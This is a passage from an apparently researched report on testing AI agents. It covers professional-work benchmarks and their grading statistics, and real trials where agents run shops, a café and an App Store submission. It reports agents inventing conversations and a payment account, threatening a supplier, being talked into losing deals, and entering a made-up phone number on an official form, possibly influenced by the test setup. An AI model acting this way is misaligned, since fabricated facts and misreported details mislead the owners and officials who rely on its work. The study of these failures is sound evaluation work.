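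| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always found a permitted plan, but most of its plans no longer did the job well enough. A shop agent with the same weakness might respond to a ban on hot food by stocking cold soup. Some models also kept making the same mistake. On average across the ten tested, 18% of attempts ended early because the agent twice in a row broke only constraints it already knew about.

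The agents wrote plans but never carried them out, so a bad proposal did no harm, and the simulated user explained exactly what was wrong with it. In a shop, the agent might learn about a constraint only after spending $300 on a microwave that the landlord won't allow.

### How long, how much and for how long

None of these tests measures how quickly an agent recovers, even though a shop loses money every day that a problem lasts. Rabanser and colleagues leave out the time to repair because they treat it as a property of the infrastructure rather than the agent. They list recovery over long sessions as an open question.

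Suppose the shop makes a profit of $40 a day, and its drinks supplier closes on day 31. The agent finds out on day 35, when a delivery doesn't come, and a new supplier's first delivery arrives on day 41. Profit is $10 a day in the meantime. The new supplier charges more, so profit is then $36 a day for the remaining 50 days of the trial. Four measures would describe this recovery:

- Time to detect is the time from the disruption to the first action that shows that the agent knows about it. Here it is four days.
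- Time to recover is the time from the disruption until results return to a level set in advance and stay there for a set period. If the level is 90% of normal profit and the period is a week, it is ten days.
- Value lost is the total shortfall compared with what the shop would have made without the disruption. Here it is $500 (10 × $30 + 50 × $4), and $200 of that comes after the agent has officially recovered.
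- The repair lasts if results hold up at a later check and the next disruption of the same kind does less damage. If the agent again relies on a single supplier, it has restored sales but left the shop just as exposed.

The loss from the closure depends on what would have happened without it, since profit might have fallen anyway if half the office was on holiday. An evaluator can run copies of a simulated shop from day 30 with and without the closure, just as Freeciv can be restarted from a saved game. The copies will still differ by chance. If their final balances have a standard deviation of $300, ten runs with the closure and ten without would measure a $500 loss with a standard error of about $134 (300 × √(2/10)). A real shop can't be copied, so a live trial would have to estimate the loss from earlier sales.

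Starting every agent from the same saved shop would also solve the problem of the full and empty stockrooms, but it would leave out preparation, which is part of the ability being tested. A good shopkeeper has spare stock and a second supplier's phone number before anything goes wrong. To measure how well agents prepare, an evaluator has to let each one reach day 31 in its own shop.

A test also needs false alarms, such as simulated deliveries that are late for no important reason. In Vending-Bench, the right response to a missing delivery was to wait. An agent that replaces its supplier whenever a van is an hour late would detect every real closure quickly, but it would lose discounts and goodwill. The evaluator should therefore count what the agent spends on problems that would have resolved without its intervention.

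### When the old plan no longer works

An agent can recover from some disruptions by returning to its original plan, for example by retrying a payment, restoring a lost price list or finding another supplier of the same drink. Other disruptions require a new plan. If the shop's largest group of customers moves to another building, retrying won't bring back their coffee orders, so the agent has to find other products to sell or other customers.

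Researchers in automated planning have long treated adapting a plan and building one from scratch as different problems. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, from the 1990s, describes a planner that starts from an existing plan and can remove earlier commitments as well as add new ones, whereas a planner that builds a plan from scratch only adds them. An agent running a coffee business that has lost its customers has to decide how much of its plan to undo. It might keep its prices and change the menu, or stop selling coffee altogether.

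The injected faults in Rabanser and colleagues' study test only whether an agent can return to its old plan, since the task and its correct answer stay the same. *AdaPlanBench* requires new plans, but agents don't have to carry them out. Vending-Bench 2 could require new plans in a running business, but its final balance doesn't show whether an agent changed its plan or succeeded with the old one. Abandoning a plan that used to work, when money is already tied up in it, is the part of recovery these tests cover least.

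Recovery is also harder to score, because the old level of profit may no longer be possible. Suppose the shop made $40 a day before its customers left, and the best possible plan would now make $20. An agent that makes $18 has achieved 90% of what is possible but would fail a threshold of 90% of the old profit. One way to set a fair target is to have other agents or experienced people start fresh under the new conditions and measure how much they make.

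Giving up can also be the right decision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong to close its vending business, because it still had most of its money and the goods were on their way. But if the best remaining plan would lose $5 a day, an agent does better to close the shop and return the remaining money to its owner than to keep trying until the account is empty.

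## Benchmarks built from paid professional work

The tests so far mostly isolate a single ability. Another way to find out whether agents could do people's jobs is to give them the kind of work that professionals do for money and compare the results. Five benchmarks take this approach:

- **GDPval** (OpenAI, September 2025) has 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment.
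- **The Remote Labor Index** (Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI, October 2025) has 240 freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring.
- **APEX-Agents** (Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI) has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.
- **Agents' Last Exam** (a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, June 2026) has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields.
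- **GDPx** (SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, November 2026) has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law.

The best published scores range from 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index to 74% on GDPval. Much of the difference comes from how the designers chose and graded the tasks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean agents are better at that kind of work.

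### Where the tasks come from

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They consider the Remote Labor Index the most realistic of the three in its choice of tasks, because actual clients ordered the work. Freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork supplied old projects for an average of $41 each. The original clients had paid about $600 on average, and the work had averaged 29 hours. A few long projects, such as an animated set of earbuds that took 60 hours, raise these averages. Scale AI puts the medians at about 11.5 hours and $200.

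Evaluators must be able to judge each result by looking at it or listening to it, so the collection leans towards video, 3D models, product design and music. It contains little of the research and writing that fill most office jobs.

Experts invented the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents. For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked occupations where people work mainly on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. These experts averaged 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours and an APEX-Agents task about two. Invented tasks can cover many occupations evenly, but the people who write them may leave out what makes the real job awkward.

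For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had completed over days or weeks. The team accepted only tasks with a checkable result. The paper's example of an unsuitable task is "design an RPG game with monsters", because there is nothing to check the game against. Rebuilding an existing game is suitable, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This rule makes grading more reliable, but it removes the agent's decision about what to build, which is a large part of what makes a task open-ended.

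In SemiAnalysis's *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can profit from the strongest models, so they left government, real estate and insurance out of the benchmark. Fourteen startups supplied the tasks. These startups sell training data to AI companies, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Some models may therefore have been trained on similar material, and the startups gain if their tasks expose weaknesses that AI companies will pay to fix.

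Some designers also made their tasks hard on purpose. Mercor used AI models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models rarely solve. A low score on either benchmark partly reflects that choice. Clients decided what the Remote Labor Index projects involved, so its scores are a better guide to how much real work of this kind agents can do.

### What the agent receives

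In GDPval, an agent gets written instructions, sometimes with a few files, and hands in a finished document. For the medical equipment quote, it gets the buyer's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant international standards online. In the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets a client's brief and materials. For the ring, the materials are a photo and a table of measurements, and the agent has to replace the stone with one of a different shape and deliver a 3D model with realistic images.

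In both benchmarks, the agent starts with almost everything it needs, whereas an office worker usually has to find it first. APEX-Agents includes some of this searching, because its agents work among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. They have no access to the web. Under30CEO describes a GDPx finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. The default time limit is eight hours.

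Agents' Last Exam gives agents a virtual computer with professional software and five hours to work. In 34% of the public tasks, the main tool is a graphical program, but agents mostly avoided these programs and wrote scripts instead. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. Many of these failures came from a lack of professional knowledge, which getting better at using graphical programs wouldn't fix.

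### Grading without an answer key

An advertisement or sales report has no single correct version, so these benchmarks have people compare the agent's work with a professional's. In GDPval, experts see both without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide by majority whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, according to Scale Labs. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

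A human professional wouldn't score 100% in such a comparison either. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best GDPval score, 74%, from winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. With the same share of ties, an agent as good as the professionals would win 43% and lose 43%, for a score of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore well above parity on these tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a second competent freelancer would probably also do worse than the original freelancer on some projects, just as maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches.

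Counting ties as successes also affects how models compare. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by three points when ties counted as successes, and by ten points when only wins counted.

APEX-Agents uses rubrics, which are lists of specific things that a good answer should contain. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European law. An answer might earn points for reaching the right conclusion and for identifying the relevant facts. An AI model checks the answer against each item in the rubric. This is faster than comparing whole documents, but a good idea earns no points if the rubric's writer didn't foresee it.

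Agents' Last Exam grades mostly with programs that compare the agent's files with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet before its quality counts. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make it crash, however accurate the finished part would be. A model judges some images and videos, but only by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. Grading programs can reject valid work, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed.

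In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis replaces the experts with a model. Gemini 3 Pro compares two agents' work on the 220 public GDPval tasks, and the results go into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, if one agent leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An agent rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the comparisons between them. Because the comparisons include no human work, the rating can rank agents but can't show whether any of them match professionals.

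### How often graders agree

An evaluator can check a grading method by having two people grade the same work, or a person and a model.

| What the graders decide | Two humans agree | A model and a human agree |
|---|---|---|
| Which document is better (GDPval) | 71% | About 66% |
| Whether an answer meets a point in a rubric (finance and law questions) | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Whether a project is good enough (Remote Labor Index) | 94.4% | – |

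The 71% figure comes from SemiAnalysis, as reported by Under30CEO, and apparently refers to a selected set of GDPval tasks. The model's rate is calculated from the gap of about five points that the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites from OpenAI.

Suppose that one document really is better, and that each of two experts independently picks it with probability q. Ignoring ties, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

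agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 71% then means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. If an agent's work is really better on a share w of the tasks, one expert would measure this win rate:

measured win rate = q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

An agent that did better work every time would score only 82%, and a real gap of 10 points between two agents would look like 6.4 points. A model that agrees with experts 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, and the gap would shrink to 5 points. So random grading errors pull scores towards 50% and make agents look more alike than they are. (Real judgements are messier, because two experts can want different things from a document without either being wrong.)

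Scores also depend partly on which tasks happen to be chosen. If GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 were graded on the 220 public tasks, their three-point gap would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, assuming the results are independent. With all 1,320 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. A lead of two or three points on GDPval is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, but a lead of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

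The rubric figures come from Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a set of 1,100 finance and law questions from 182 professionals. Its model grader agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, so replacing a second expert with the model seems to make the grading little worse. The typical task has 16 or 17 criteria, so some random errors cancel out in the total score, but a consistent bias, such as favoring confident writing, would not.

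Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but early agents failed almost every project, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Early scores were also sensitive to any small bias towards accepting work. If the panel wrongly accepted one bad project in 100, an agent that failed every project would score 1%. That error is large when the best score is 2.5% but modest when it is 15.8%.

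Replacing human evaluators has proved harder on the Remote Labor Index than on benchmarks graded by rubric. The Center for AI Safety built a model grader that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and tuned it so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The grader then accepted too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in almost the right order.

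One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a grader that was accurate enough for older models can fail once newer ones produce work that looks good on the surface. The client wanted a realistic image of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce a convincing picture. To notice the flaws in the model, the grader has to open the 3D file and look around, but today's agents are poor at operating professional software.

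### From 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best rate to 4.2%. In July, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That result covered 218 of the 240 projects, and would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which is consistent with 38 successes in 240.

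Fable 5's rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points (√(0.158 × 0.842 / 240)), so its 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by two points, or five projects, which could easily be chance.

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also improved. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the latest round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it or run out of money. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the first upgrades, so more time and software were not enough. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked under nearly the same conditions, except that Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. Fable 5 costs more per token,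 so its budget didn't buy three times as many tokens.

If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. This is an upper limit on the agent's own cost, because many attempts used less than the full budget, but it leaves out the cost of checking which projects are acceptable. A client who could predict where the agent would succeed, and used it only there, would pay much less per acceptable project.

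Fable 5's other work is often close to usable but not good enough. Its ring looks far better than the older models' rings, but up close the metal claws holding the stone are crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three Fable 5 projects and wouldn't accept any of them as finished work.

METR's time horizon doesn't work on these projects, because agents' success rates stay flat or rise slightly, instead of falling, as the work takes people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. So an agent's record on short jobs is a poor guide to which long jobs it can do, at least across such varied work.

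The published results don't include the models released since Fable 5, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current best rate may well be higher.

### Why one exam gives 24% and under 1%

Sun and colleagues report that the best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and that the average pass rate on the hardest tasks is below 1%. The two figures cover different tasks and different agents.

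The public tasks fall into three overlapping groups. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, did as follows:

| Group | Tasks | Fully passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: agents can already do part of the work | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from every field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest tasks | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The 24.0% figure counts each distinct task once, so the two easier groups account for all of it. The figure below 1% is the average for the main combinations of models and scaffolds on the Last-Exam group alone. Four of these combinations passed one task each, or 2.6% of the group's tasks, and the rest passed none.

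The designers put tasks in the hardest group because most agents failed them, so a pass rate near zero is expected there. The group will be useful for noticing when agents start to pass, but the low rate doesn't mean that agents can do less than 1% of professional work. Partial credit can make agents look more capable than they are. An agent with an average score of 64.7% on the Near-Term tasks still leaves most of them unfinished, and a client may have no use for a partly finished animation.

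A good score on one benchmark does not guarantee a good score on another. The same agent scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but passes 23.3% of the 105 exam tasks that agents can attempt without a graphical desktop.

### GDPx in its first month

On the launch leaderboard for SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. By 26 November, less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

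Each score is an average over three attempts, and all 11 fields count equally. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use pass-or-fail grading and others give partial credit. Because the grading differs, Opus 5.5's score of 12% doesn't mean it can do 12% of the work in these fields. At launch, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 therefore averaged about 14.7% in the other nine fields (12.0 × 11 / 9).

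The benchmark has 206 tasks, about 19 per field, so each task is worth roughly half a point of the total score. The 1.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon is about two tasks. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon cost $16.29, which may matter more to a buyer than the gap in score.

Safety filters also affect the ranking. Several developers block their models from some requests in cybersecurity and biology, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Without the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), GPT-6 Astra would have come first at launch. Kan and colleagues think either ranking is defensible. A company that needs a security test should count refusals as failures, because it won't get the test, but someone forecasting what AI will be able to do should leave them out.

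### What these tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to come with gains in real usefulness. But they don't think high scores would show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. Such tasks are only part of most jobs, in which people also have to find out what a client wants, show a draft, respond to comments and remember how the company does things.

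Brand and Burnham expect that if agents reached high scores, office work would change as programming has. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning them, handing them to agents and checking the results. They base this judgement on how the tasks work, and whether such scores predict productivity is a separate question.

Their criticism applies least to freelance work, where a person often starts with little more than a brief. Some scores may also have been too low for technical reasons. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that Remote Labor Index agents used. APEX-Agents gave its agents 79 tools to choose from, many of which only repackaged ordinary Python software that the models were probably better at using.

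Two later benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx, add longer projects, more professional software and thousands of files to search. But none of the five benchmarks tests much of what the shop in the office building requires.

| Benchmark | Persuasion | Judgement under uncertainty | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts read the sales quote, but no buyer responds to it | Little: the facts are in the task or on the web | None |
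| Remote Labor Index | No client to talk to | Some: the agent has to interpret the brief and can't ask | None planned |
| APEX-Agents | None | Some: the agent has to decide which files matter | None |
| Agents' Last Exam | None | Little: every task needs a checkable result | None planned, though agents can make errors of their own |
| GDPx | None reported | Some: the agent has to find the facts itself | None reported |

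A few GDPval tasks have become less uncertain over time. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but an agent with web access can now look up what happened. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks have this problem.

Epoch AI has since tried to include more of the context by testing agents on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to gather information and meet the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the employee standard. A report that earns two thirds of the points can still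 need so much checking and correction that a manager would have preferred to write it themselves. The tasks come from one small organisation, but the people who set them know exactly what the work is for.

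## Agents given real shops, accounts and projects

In benchmarks of paid work, an agent reads instructions, submits a result and never deals with the client. In other trials, several groups have given agents real money, real customers or a real Apple account. Some of these trials closely resemble the shop in the office building.

### A fridge and some tungsten cubes

In 2025, for the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. It could also search the web and keep notes.

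Claudius had real customers, but Anthropic says that Claudius's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler and also restocked the fridge. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well Claudius would bargain with an independent supplier.

Claudius lost money, often in ways a human shopkeeper would have avoided. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

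Claudius's biggest loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee jokingly asked for one, and then others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One of them questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who the customer said made up 99% of the shop's customers. A shop that gives nearly everyone 25% off has to mark its goods up by a third just to break even. Claudius called the customer's point excellent and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

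On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. After a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another firm to restock the shop and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or how Claudius recovered. Under a test that measured only recovery time, the episode would count as a success, even though the recovery followed a second delusion.

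Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful items. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix most of its failures.

### A chief executive who said yes

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also describes new tools that showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, tracked customers and suppliers, and let it collect payment before ordering. Claudius could check prices in a web browser, though a person still had to approve every purchase. Anthropic also made it research costs and delivery times before answering a request. This usually led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

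The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models or the labour of stocking the shelves, and it doesn't mention rent. The figures are good evidence that Claudius had stopped selling most things below cost, but not that the business could support itself.

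Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which was to act as "CEO" by setting targets and enforcing discipline. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. In their place, Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved 89% of them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

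Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed branded goods such as T-shirts and hats, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Customers could still persuade the agents to pursue bad ideas. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop and the engineer settling any difference from the January price in cash. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know that law, but more of them might have questioned whether a snack shop should bet on onion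 prices.

The CEO, Cash, also briefly lost its job during a vote on its name. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius accepted the claim. After somebody proposed "Big Mihir" instead, Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual CEO, and the people overseeing the trial had to reinstate Cash.

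Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the set-up. The reporters talked a machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). So the mostly profitable weeks depended partly on who the customers were.

### Too many changes at once

Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff over the same period and kept adjusting them throughout, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better models. Anthropic says the two phases are not clearly separated. It considers the new procedures among the most useful changes, but this is an informed impression, since it never ran the shop with all the other changes but without the procedures.

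Some of the improvement came from changes outside the agents. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes with a logo.

Separating just two of these causes would take four shops, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools. A simulation could run all four, but the office had only one group of customers. If those customers had used the shops one after another, they would have brought their tricks from each shop to the next.

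### A lease on Union Street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a street-front shop in San Francisco. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

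The rent is $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. That comes to $270,000 over the lease, so Luna's $100,000 would cover only 13 months of rent even if it bought nothing else. The store had lost about $13,000 by the time of the report.

Luna estimated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks too low, because rent is about $247 a day and one clerk working eight hours at $22 an hour costs $176, which leaves $77 for stock, electricity and the model. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely.

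Some of Luna's early mistakes resembled those of Claudius. Luna ordered far too many scented candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost.

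Luna gave a more positive account in Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the store's website. Thirteen days after the opening, it wrote that revenue was growing and that it had launched a book club and arranged to sell work by local artists. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), published two days later, described the store as "limping along". Both may be true, because a new shop's sales can grow for two weeks and still fall far short of the rent.

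In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and instead gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

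This makes it hard to say how far Luna runs the store. In Fortune (2026), Petersson described Andon Labs' shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". But in the dismissal, humans decided there was a problem, told the agent where to look and made the final decision. A clerk quoted by Slashdot said it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager", particularly when employees needed time off.

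By September, Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot. The balance almost certainly leaves out some expenses, so the real loss is probably larger. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, which would leave only $2,500 of the $40,000 for the clerks' wages, the stock and the model costs that revenue didn't cover.

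The store still wasn't making a profit in the latest report, from 29 November. *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* (유, 2026) reports that Andon Labs acknowledges this and points to high rent and wages. The same article reports that the company's real vending machines had become profitable by the end of 2025. The difference may not be due to the agents, since a vending machine needs no sales staff and much less space. Nobody has run the same store with a human manager, who might also have lost money in the first eight months if they had to pay $7,500 a month.

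### A café with no food

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona started in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up the business, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs says this happened because Mona forgets earlier orders once they no longer fit into the text the model can read at once.

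Mona made another mistake in the summer, when it stopped ordering all fresh food because staff were throwing away unsold pastries. In November, the only thing to eat was a chocolate ball wrapped in plastic, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). A barista described groups of office workers and families who came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. Andon Labs had by then moved Mona from a Google model to a newer one from OpenAI, but the display case was still empty.

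Mona did eliminate the waste. The decision may have lasted for months because a café's records show discarded buns but not customers who leave without buying anything. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona costs at least as much as the café takes in.

### Forty-five minutes of work and ten days of waiting

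Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, a project with a clear end point. They were less interested in the programming than in the rest of the process, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by people the agent doesn't control.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting service GitHub. The researchers did two dry runs that stopped before submission, and spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the set-up. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

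A pass/fail score would have recorded a pass. The logs, the bills and the app itself contain much more, as Kapoor and colleagues describe:

- **Human help.** People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable, either because Apple requires a person for certain steps, such as approving the final release, or because the scaffold crashed.
- **Lost credentials.** The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent couldn't find the login details it had received earlier and asked for help. It then found a key in the expected folder and carried on without logging in again.
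- **An invented phone number.** Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. Nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs.
- **Defects.** A switch for turning on sound does nothing, and the screenshot in the App Store has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway.
- **Cost.** The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of this, and the agent spent almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.
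- **An unprompted saving.** Partway through the wait, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

Some of these facts make the agent look better than a pass alone would, and some make it look worse. The invented phone number is the most worrying for anyone who wants to let an agent fill in official forms unsupervised. The agent had asked for help with the credentials, so it could have asked for the number too, and there was no obvious way to predict which missing details it would ask about and which it would make up.

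The researchers had told the agent that this was a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which they think may have encouraged it to make up a phone number. They disclosed the test because leading models increasingly recognise tests anyway, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. This reasoning holds for measuring ability but not for interpreting the made-up phone number, because an agent whose owner is happy to answer questions might behave differently.

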